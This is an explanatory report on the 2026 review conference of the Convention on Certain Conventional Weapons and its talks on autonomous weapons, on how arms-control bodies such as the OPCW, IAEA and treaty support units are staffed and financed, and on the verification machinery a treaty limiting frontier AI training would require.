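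The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented its report to the preparatory committee a few days after it was adopted. His account is in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine transcript of the session. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years, and he had held many informal consultations in between. During the second session of 2024, he had suggested a draft text that combined the proposals governments had made so far, and delegations revised it until the last day.

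The group agreed on elements covering these subjects:

- what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system for the purposes of the Convention
- how international humanitarian law applies to such systems
- human judgement and control over them, and how people exercise it
- measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, including a requirement that its effects can be understood
- responsibility and accountability

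For the first element, the December 2025 draft characterised these weapons as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Delegations made many changes after that, so the final wording may differ.

Agreement was uncertain to the end. On 4 September itself, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition might prevent it (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Delegates from the two countries spent about 15 hours amending the text during the Geneva talks, according to RBC-Ukraine. They removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. Austria complained to the preparatory committee that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It thought the result fell well short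 of its hopes but was still a solid basis for a treaty.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus. That figure counts all parties to the Convention, not just those that took part or liked the outcome. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* notes that the text was not yet public.

The report was still a step forward. Definitions had divided the parties for a decade, and in 2021 China had said it would accept binding measures only if the parties agreed on definitions. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". But the group left the hardest question to the review conference. It recommended only that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

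### The preparatory committee

The Non-Aligned Movement was supposed to provide the conference's president but could not present a candidate. On 17 June 2026 the Western group nominated Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador. The parties accepted him a week later through a silence procedure, less than five months before the conference opened.

The preparatory committee met from 7 to 9 September. According to the UN's transcript of the first session, it came close to repeating the dispute that had stalled earlier meetings. Thöni asked the parties to confirm the rules of procedure. Russia agreed on the condition that outside organisations speak only about their own field and not accuse governments, which was milder than its conditions in 2025. Thöni took note of the remarks and promised to uphold the rights of delegations, and nobody objected. The committee could then meet formally, with a live webcast.

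This compromise was useful but temporary. Russia said it could be flexible because the committee dealt with technical preparations, and insisted that its consent set no precedent. It also reminded delegates that a compromise proposed by the chair of the conference under Amended Protocol II had failed, and blamed the failure mainly on European Union countries. The parties had about ten weeks to find a solution before the main conference.

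### What governments wanted

Most governments wanted to move on to negotiations. In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for them. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against and nine states abstained, including China. The resolution could express support for a treaty but could not give the Convention's expert group a new mandate.

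The main proposals before the conference differed in both substance and timetable:

| | Preferred outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding treaty | One year |
| International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups | Binding treaty | One year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | Five years |
| Russia | New mandate for the expert group, no new restrictions | Not specified |

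The Red Cross wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed or used to target people, and to restrict the rest. It is concerned that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot properly distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. The UN human rights office also worried that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

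Russia replied that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional limits. It thought these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. This would leave a commander's obligations largely to national policy. Austria had warned the preparatory committee against such a patchwork of national interpretations.

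Britain's delegate praised the expert group's report and wanted a mandate that built on it, but did not call for a treaty. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Supporters of a treaty also had to explain how they would bring in the countries that make autonomous weapons. Diplomats had argued in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries it bound produced no such weapons. Campaigners pointed to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which made those weapons far less acceptable even though many military powers never joined. The analogy is limited because autonomy is a feature of many different weapons, some of which armies consider essential.

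Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments could agree a treaty in 15 months and rejected the American plan to take five years. Fifteen months is plausible for a group of willing countries, but under the consensus rule the expert group had just taken three years to produce a non-binding text.

### Five days in November

The conference stalled on its first morning. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, although its representative promised his country's "full, positive and constructive support". The parties could not adopt an agenda. Thöni suspended the session before noon for informal talks, but six hours later he still had no solution.

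The parties met behind closed doors for much of the week and held only a handful of public sessions, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which reproduces a report by the news agency AFP. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest at the exclusion of states outside the treaty. The complaint had some basis, since Article 8 lets such states take full part in a conference on a new protocol.

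By Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline, and delegates had to move to a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing the main assembly hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. During what was supposed to be a short break before midnight, a crowd of delegates stood around the Russian representative. Later, fifteen negotiators met on a staircase.

AFP saw a draft that would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would have restated the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons and covered ways to implement it, possibly with further rules where appropriate. The plan was already modest compared with the ban that campaigners wanted. One diplomat said a single delegation was still actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

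The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, did not accept that only one country was to blame. "Nobody's innocent", he told journalists, and suggested that others were behind Russia. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, gives some support to both views. It reports that diplomats accused Russia of delaying on purpose and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. But the United States would not commit to a binding treaty either, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

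Those countries did not need to block anything as long as Russia was doing it. Under majority voting, the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules could probably have obtained a negotiating mandate, but they would have started negotiations without the commitment of several leading arms producers.

### A mandate to "elaborate"

The parties reached agreement sometime after four in the morning. The main change was that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument, because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Thöni explained the change of verb to reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which translates the new term as "develop".

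The group has two years and must work by consensus. It will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak, Thöni said at the closing press conference that the parties could also choose a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. They will decide this at the end.

The change of verb probably affects what governments have promised more than it affects the daily work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, expected the process to require intensive negotiations, although the mandate does not use that word. Delegates will still have to argue over each sentence, but a government that opposes a treaty can take part without having agreed that there should be one.

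This is progress from the 2023 mandate. The group must now produce an instrument, not just the elements of one, and must address its legal form. It also inherits a text it has already agreed on. But any party can still block the final step, and Russia's general position on new restrictions had not changed by September.

Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. She urged the parties to begin work the following Monday. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told reporters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

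The Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Campaigners were harsher, with Stop Killer Robots criticizing a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk group, said governments had decided to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Some observers and former military officials thought states should prepare to continue outside the Convention.

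### The review that did not take place

Item 12 on the conference's 21-item draft agenda was the review of the "scope and operation" of the Convention and its protocols, the task that gives these conferences their name. The parties never carried it out. Nakamitsu called this particularly unfortunate at a time when wars were multiplying and killing many civilians.

The omission got little attention compared with the talks on autonomous weapons, but a review would have let the parties discuss why fewer than half of them file compliance reports each year, or how armies are applying the existing rules on mines and incendiary weapons. The parties had budgeted 398,500 dollars for the conference and its preparatory committee. If they keep holding review conferences every five years, the next will be in 2031. They could take up the subject at an annual meeting before then, but they would again need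 to agree on the rules first.

There is no sign that a shortage of money or staff caused this failure. The parties had a president, a room, interpreters and a draft agenda, but they had not agreed on who could speak.

### Money and meetings in 2027 and 2028

The conference's final document was not available in late November 2026. Press reports covered the autonomous weapons mandate but not what the parties decided about their budget, the support unit or the next two years' meetings. Financial matters were item 15 on the draft agenda, and the conference may have dealt with them in a few paragraphs on the last night, as earlier annual meetings did after days of dispute.

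These decisions were urgent because the five-year budget ended in 2026. If an expert session were to start on 1 March 2027, as early in the year as the one in 2026, the money for it would be due under the 90-day rule on 1 December 2026, ten days after the conference ended.

At 2026 rates, two years of expert meetings under the new mandate would cost about 651,000 dollars with ten meeting days a year, or 1.12 million dollars with twenty.

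Under the usual timetable, the group's work would also end in a year without a review conference. An annual meeting would then have to decide whether to adopt the instrument, as in 2003 with Protocol V. Since 2023 these meetings have struggled to confirm their own rules. One party's objection would block the instrument, even if the experts had agreed on the whole text.

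## How do other arms treaties staff and pay for their work?

Most arms treaties have either a handful of officials or an organisation with hundreds of staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a 2026 budget of 82.9 million euros (about 91 million dollars), according to OPCW (2025). That is roughly 67 times the 2025 bills for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By contrast, the support unit for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) had a 2025 budget of 497,138 Swiss francs, according to the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report*.

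The table compares eight arrangements. Older figures carry their year, and those marked "about" are rough.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Who pays | Unpaid contributions | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, support unit | 4 posts | About $500,000 (2008, for 3 posts) | Parties | About $380,000 (2017) | Supports meetings, circulates reports |
| Mine ban treaty, support unit | Small team | Depends on pledges | Donors for the unit, parties for meetings | 44 states in debt (July 2018) | Advises governments |
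| Cluster munitions treaty, support unit | Small team | CHF 497,138 (2025) | Parties, with extra from a few | 41 of 110 billed states paid nothing (2025) | Advises governments |
| Arms Trade Treaty, secretariat | Small team | About $980,000 (2017) | Parties and other participating states | $185,877 (June 2017) | Collects reports, helps arrange assistance |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | Meeting costs only | Parties | $610,781 (July 2024) | None of its own |
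| OPCW | About 500 | €82.9 million (2026) | Parties | About €20 million (November 2026) | Inspects industrial and military sites, investigates alleged use |
| Preparatory Commission for the nuclear test ban treaty | About 300 | About $130 million | Signatories | Funding problems (August 2026) | Monitors for explosions, cannot yet inspect |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safeguards department | About 800 | Share of about $555 million for the whole agency | Members | United States and China late (2026) | Inspects nuclear sites |

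The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the IAEA's annual budget at 45 per cent, "roughly $250 million". If that is what the two countries owe, the whole budget is about $555 million, which fits the agency's size better than a total of $250 million. The article also counts 800 inspectors, which probably includes analysts and technicians.

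### Small units and borrowed offices

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit much like that of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNODA's *Implementation Support Unit* explains that the parties set it up in 2006 in the same Geneva branch. It supports meetings, encourages more states to join and handles the exchange of confidence-building measures, yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories. The parties added a fourth post in 2022. They have renewed the unit's mandate at every review conference, most recently until 2027. They decide by consensus, so one objection at the next review conference could in principle end the mandate.

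The units for the mine ban and cluster munitions treaties are outside the UN, hosted by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. In 2025 the centre gave the cluster munitions unit accounting, recruitment, computing, offices and other services worth 138,037 francs, nearly a third of what the unit spent. A small unit can therefore cost more than its budget shows, because another institution covers part of the cost.

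The cluster munitions unit received 517,743 francs in 2025, which exceeded its budget only because nine states gave 193,242 francs more than they owed. Sweden, Spain and Switzerland provided nearly three-quarters of this extra money. Ordinary contributions came to about 324,500 francs, about 120,000 less than the unit spent.

One reason is that the parties disagree about whether they have to pay. The CCM Implementation Support Unit's *Financial Procedures of the Implementation Support Unit* (2025) divides the unit's bill into two equal parts, one for its work on formal meetings and one for its work during the rest of the year. Some governments consider only the first part mandatory, because the treaty mentions the cost of meetings. Others confuse the unit's bill with the UN's separate bill for the same meetings. A 2017 review recommended merging the two parts, but the parties have not done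 so.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, has its own secretariat in Geneva. The treaty requires a "minimized structure", and the secretariat mainly collects reports, supports meetings and matches governments that need help with those that offer it. By June 2017, only 58 of the 124 states billed had paid anything, according to Control Arms' *Third Informal Preparatory Meeting for the 2017 Conference of States Parties* (2017). Their payments covered 81 per cent of the money due, so most of the states that had not paid owed little. Sweden calculated that an annual shortfall of a fifth of the budget would add up to a full year's budget within five years.

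Donors were more generous to projects. The treaty's Voluntary Trust Fund, which pays for projects that help governments carry out the treaty, received almost two million dollars in the first five months of that year, about twice what the secretariat had billed. Governments can decide what a voluntary gift pays for and take credit for it, which is harder when they are paying a share of staff salaries.

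The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, has no secretariat. The UN staffs its review conferences and preparatory meetings, and the parties pay for them. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It therefore relies on one of the largest inspection systems in arms control, run by a separate organization. This was possible because the IAEA already existed when governments negotiated the treaty in the 1960s.

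### What the large bodies do with the money

The IAEA's inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to The Korea Times. They compare a plant's records with the nuclear material on site and check the seals and cameras that monitor it between visits. Laboratories analyse samples, including dust from inside buildings, which can contain traces of enriched uranium that a government has not declared. Analysts in Vienna combine the results with satellite images and trade data.

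The test ban commission spends most of its money on sensors. Its network of around 300 stations and laboratories worldwide records shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna processes the signals around the clock and sends the results to member states. The treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). Until it is in force, the commission can report a suspicious event but cannot send inspectors to the site.

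The OPCW allocates 33.2 million euros of its 2026 budget, or 40 per cent, to verification. Its staff check that countries destroy the chemical weapons they have declared, and they visit chemical factories. In 2025 they inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspectors also need substantial training to stay competent. In the months before the March 2026 meeting of the Executive Council, the body of 41 states that oversees the organisation, 53 inspectors spent 984 days in training, an average of more than 18 days each.

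The OPCW's work in Syria is the clearest example of what an organisation can do between conferences. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW learned that more than 100 sites might have been part of the old chemical weapons programme. From March 2025 to March 2026 its staff visited 20 of them, took 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. The Syrian authorities also handed over 50,000 pages. Rotating teams have worked from Damascus since October 2025.

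The inspectors had arranged to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo and asked the Syrian authorities to keep them there. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them in December. The inspectors went to the scrapyard, found what may have been parts of the cylinders and reported this to all member states. A permanent staff could not prevent the loss, but it could discover and record it within days.

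### A chemical inspection from declaration to report

Most inspections are much more routine. As an example, take a factory that makes thiodiglycol, a chemical with uses in inks and dyes that is also one step away from mustard gas. It belongs to the Convention's "Schedule 2", a list of chemicals that pose a significant risk but also have some commercial uses. The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention lays down what happens:

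1. The factory reports its production to its own government, which sends a declaration to OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The government also declares the factory's plans for the following year. For this chemical, the duty to declare starts above one tonne a year, and inspections start above ten tonnes.
2. OPCW chooses the factory for an inspection and tells the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site.
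3. The factory's managers brief the inspectors on the site, its safety rules and its activities. This may take no more than three hours, so that a long presentation cannot use up the inspection.
4. The inspectors have up to 96 hours. They walk through the plant, interview staff and compare the declaration with records of raw materials, production and sales. They need to establish that the quantities match, that none of the chemical has gone to a forbidden use and that the plant is not making the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1.
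5. They can ask for samples, which the factory's staff normally take while the inspectors watch. The team analyses them on site where possible. If it cannot, OPCW can send them to laboratories that it has tested and approved.
6. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the government its preliminary findings in writing and discusses anything that is unclear.
7. The inspectors complete a factual report within ten days. The government can add comments, and the report reaches the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

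If doubts remain after the inspectors have gathered the facts, the Director-General asks the government concerned for an explanation. If the answer does not settle the matter, the governments on the Executive Council decide what to do.

Only 49 of the 200 inspections in 2025 were at Schedule 2 sites. Another 130 were at ordinary chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals but could perhaps switch to them. The annex limits these inspections to 24 hours on site and requires 120 hours' notice. The remaining 21 covered 11 sites with Schedule 1 chemicals and 10 with the less sensitive chemicals of Schedule 3.

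This procedure works only if the government has declared the factory. For hidden sites, the treaty lets any party request a challenge inspection of another party's territory at short notice. The OPCW must stay ready to carry one out and report on its readiness to the Executive Council, as it did in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No party has ever requested one. The organisation therefore pays for a capacity that governments have been unwilling to use, although it may deter some cheating.

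### The large bodies run out of cash too

On 23 November 2026, OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that about 20 million euros of the year's contributions, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*.

The main cause was unpaid US contributions. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its 17 million euros for 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If it had paid nothing more by the time of the meeting, it still owed 13.6 million euros, about two-thirds of the gap. The US State Department would not comment on particular payments but said it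 valued both the organisation's mission and efficient spending, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

The OPCW had used up its reserve of eight million euros. The reserve was about a tenth of its budget, enough to cover many late payments but less than half of what the United States alone was due to pay. The Convention has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The December pause also covers training for member states and missions to Syria, even though donors pay for part of this work. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* reports that Germany gave 1.4 million euros in November and Spain 350,000, but the money was earmarked for purposes such as Syria and training, so it could not fill the gap in the general budget. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* reports Dallafior's warning that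 planned operations would also have to stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon.

OPCW (2021) had already described an "adverse cash situation" because of unpaid contributions. In 2025 late payments forced the organisation to take three million euros from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided a further withdrawal that November. Thirty-two states were in arrears at the time.

Late payments can also leave OPCW with a surplus. It cannot spend a contribution that arrives after the end of the year on that year's work, so its books show a surplus even though inspectors may have gone without the money when they needed it. The surplus for 2023 was 3.4 million euros. OPCW's rules normally return surpluses to the parties, but in November 2025 the parties made an exception and let OPCW keep the money, with about half going to security and the rest to the general budget and the work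 in Syria. The Convention's parties might have avoided some of their trouble before 2017 if they had kept their surpluses in this way.

The IAEA also faced a funding shortage in 2026. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The Korea Times attributes the shortage to late payments by the United States and China. In August, the European Union warned that funding problems threatened the test ban commission's monitoring network.

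A small institutional base is at least cheap to rescue. When the mine ban treaty's 2016 meeting ran short of cash, the host country, Chile, covered part of the cost of interpretation. The parties also cut the meeting from five days to four and the languages from six to three, as the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Financial predictability and sustainability of United Nations assessed contributions* (2018) explains. Nine governments kept the cluster munitions unit going in 2025 with less than 200,000 francs. Finding a donor to cover someone else's shortfall of 13.6 million euros is much harder.

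### What happens to debtors

Under the small treaties, the penalty for not paying is mostly embarrassment. The UN publishes a monthly list of what each state owes under the mine ban treaty, and since 2018 it has written to states with at least two years of arrears. At the end of July 2018, 31 of the 44 debtors owed less than 500 dollars each, while eight states owed 95 per cent of the money. The treaty's president concluded that it might make more sense to approach these few governments directly than to create rules for everyone.

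Publishing what each country owes does not always get it to pay. The United Nations' *Financial report* (2024) for the Non-Proliferation Treaty lists every party's debts by review cycle. Half of the 610,781 dollars due in July 2024 was for the session about to begin, including everything that France and Russia owed, and those payments may just have been late. Venezuela owed the most, 125,846 dollars, mainly for the cycle that ended in 2022. A few small debts dated back to 1995.

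In 2017 the United States, Japan, France and Switzerland wanted the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat to publish such a list too. The cluster munitions unit has a further difficulty, because a government that considers half of its bill voluntary will not accept that it is a debtor.

The large organisations can go further. A member of the IAEA can lose its vote once it is more than two years behind on its contributions. The OPCW has a similar rule, and it offers debtors payment plans under a framework from 2006. Losing a vote matters in these bodies because they sometimes make decisions by vote. But a large contributor such as the United States could leave most of its 2026 bill unpaid and bring the organisation's operations to a halt while still far from the two-year limit.

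Governments can also withhold money selectively. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia opposed this and tried to block the 2020 budget, which included money for the new investigation team. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*. Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023) confirms that Russia then refused to pay the part of its contribution that it attributed to the team. A state that withholds only a few per cent of its contribution each year will take decades to owe two years' contributions.

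### Is a small base better?

The strongest argument for a small institutional base is that rival states can accept it. Russia has fought over observers under the Convention, but in the same period it thanked the Convention's support unit. The unit books rooms and sends reminders, so it has little power for anyone to capture or fear. At the OPCW, governments now fight over who used chemical weapons, because the organisation's findings matter.

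Staff with sensitive information also need protection, and a body that holds no secrets avoids much of the expense. After intruders forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in 2021, the organisation planned security work costing six million euros, more than the Convention's bills for four years. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its systems blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails.

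The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that states will join a treaty with a large and powerful secretariat if they want what it provides. It has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, compared with 128 for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. All 193 accepted international inspections of their chemical industries. However, governments finished negotiating the treaty in 1992, when relations between the major powers were unusually good, so it might be harder to agree on today.

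Even a small support unit can preserve a treaty's memory of how past problems were handled. Lack of memory is therefore the weakest of the critics' complaints about small bases, which they say also leave a treaty without expertise or any means of acting between meetings. In 2025, after all parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) had reported their stockpiles destroyed, one of them discovered weapons it had not known about. The CCM Implementation Support Unit explained the government's obligations, passed on other countries' experience and put it in touch with technical experts. That year the unit also helped five countries improve their requests for more time to clear contaminated land. Without the unit, each government would have had to find out for itself how others had handled the same problem.

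Small units can also remind parties to submit their reports. The cluster munitions unit received 61 of the 103 annual reports due for 2023, or 59 per cent, while fewer than half of the Convention's parties file their compliance reports in a typical year. Both units are small, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. The cluster munitions treaty makes reporting a legal duty, and its members may be more committed to it because they chose to join a complete ban.

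The other two complaints are more serious. No small unit could analyse a sample for nerve agent or keep a team in Damascus. If a government denies an accusation, the other parties have to rely on their own intelligence services, and countries without good ones must decide whose word to believe. This is tolerable for a treaty on how armies use mines, since outsiders can often see the results, but it is a much greater problem if a state can break the rules inside a closed building.

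### Do budgets follow functions?

The Convention and OPCW differ in staffing and funding mostly because governments created the two treaties for different purposes. The Convention's framework text provides for no inspections, so its parties need no inspectors, and a bigger budget would not give the support unit the right to enter a weapons factory.

The OPCW faces the same limit despite its size. It has investigators, laboratories and years of experience with allegations of chemical weapons use. But after such allegations emerged from the civil war in Sudan, its Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request, so the matter stayed with governments. The OPCW's mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria, and extending it to another country would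 take a new decision by the member states.

Once a treaty has given a body its functions, the budget determines how many of them it can perform. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW usually carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out 200 in 2025, and its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), India urged the secretariat to return to 241 a year and stay at that level. The budget was limited to "zero nominal growth", meaning the same amount of money each year regardless of inflation. India did not think money was the obstacle, and argued in *Agenda 10(e)* that 241 inspections would have fitted within the same limit. The OPCW has also cited higher travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries as obstacles.

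A frozen budget can weaken a treaty without anyone amending it. In the 1980s, the large Western contributors began to press for zero budget growth across the UN system, regardless of each organisation's tasks. A government that dislikes inspections may never win a vote to abolish them, but it can support a budget that pays for fewer each year and present this as saving money.

Governments sometimes fund a treaty's work before the treaty is in force. They have paid for the test ban commission's sensors since the 1990s, although the test ban treaty has still not taken effect. The stations have detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, so signatories already benefit from the system. The commission could detect the tests because countries were willing to host the stations and share the data. But it cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, however much its members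 spend.

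## What would a treaty on frontier AI need that this Convention lacks?

A treaty limiting frontier AI would need people who can count chips, enter data centres and test models. It would also need a body that can make decisions within days. The Convention has two officials, who have no power to inspect anything, and its parties normally make decisions once a year.

An office like the support unit might be enough for a modest AI treaty in which governments only promised to report on their national AI rules, since it could collect the reports. It would be too small once states promised not to train AI systems above a certain size, because each state would want evidence that its rivals were keeping the promise.

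*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to track AI chips, divides international AI agreements into three components: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical means of checking compliance. The Convention has rules but lacks the other two components.

### Three proposals

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, in which countries would develop the most advanced AI together instead of racing. Later work has paid more attention to how rivals could check on each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, catalogues methods for doing so.

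The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than humans would wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning the largest training runs (the computations that create new AI models) and putting nearly all AI chips under supervision. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this and that many of the numbers in the proposal are guesses.

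They cite the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. However, they consider its wording too weak for their purpose because it bans using and transferring these lasers but not testing them.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how a limit would end. He imagines China and the NATO countries agreeing to a treaty that caps the computation used for training. A new organisation would spend a fixed period working out the conditions for raising the cap.

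Governments have been less specific. Twenty-two signatories led by Finland and Norway called for human control of AI in September 2026 and suggested exploring an international institution for it. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that Germany, Spain and the European Commission signed, while the United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not. The signatories want companies to test models before release but reject a slowdown in research.

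| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | The 22 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Cap on training computation | Tests before release |
| Organs | Executive Council of the United States and China at first; technical body with seven divisions | New organisation to set conditions for raising the cap | Possible institution for standards and verification |
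| Staff | Director-General, inspectors and technical experts; no headcount | Council of AI safety experts as one option | Left open |
| Decisions | Consensus in the Council; each member can veto the technical body | Signatories keep the right to withdraw | Left open |
| Review | Conference every three years | At the end of a fixed period | Meetings when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months | None, as it is a declaration |

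### Which tasks could two officials do?

Two officials could keep a register of AI chips, though they would struggle to check it. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. The declaration would include the location, number and type of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If as many countries joined as have joined the Convention, the office would receive about 500 updates a year, plus the notices, compared with a few dozen compliance reports under the Convention.

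Finding undeclared chips takes sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use and people willing to talk. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 1,000 within ten days, but allow two years for the smallest. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so a register based on official sales would start out incomplete. National police and intelligence services would do most of the searching. This would keep the treaty body smaller, but countries without their own satellites would depend heavily on what others chose to share.

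Inspections need a permanent staff. The draft calls for continuous checks at every declared cluster, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips are running an existing model for customers, which is allowed, or training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables could make training impractical while still allowing existing models to run. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that power use and communication between chips would reveal what the chips are doing, and that such a system could be ready in under two years.

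In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They think states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. One of their solutions is to install verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, examined by all sides, whose computers could check sensitive data without revealing it to the other side. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also concludes that confident verification requires significant progress on several research problems.

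Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about verification for AI-enabled weapons, the subject of the Convention's own expert group. They expect only limited verification even after five years of work, because the weapons are mobile and governments are secretive about them. A large data centre stays in one place and draws as much power as a town, so a frontier AI treaty would in this respect be easier to verify than a protocol on autonomous weapons.

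The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. A government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The veto may be needed to get both countries to sign, but it weakens the treaty's checks on hidden sites, the issue on which they trust each other least.

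Checking chips is not enough if better algorithms let developers achieve more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research and interview people who work in related fields. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Interviewing each one for half a day a year, with two interviewers, would take 5,000 working days, or about 23 full-time staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies the small number of top researchers and the likely automation of research as important factors in verification. As AI systems do more of the research, interviews with humans will probably reveal less.

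Evaluating models requires specialists, powerful computers and a right of access to the models. In the draft, the technical body's own staff test models at its facilities or in monitored data centres, and use the results to judge whether the limits are still right. Other governments may get a summary, but not the model. Two officials could hire a contractor to run such tests but could hardly judge whether the results were sound.

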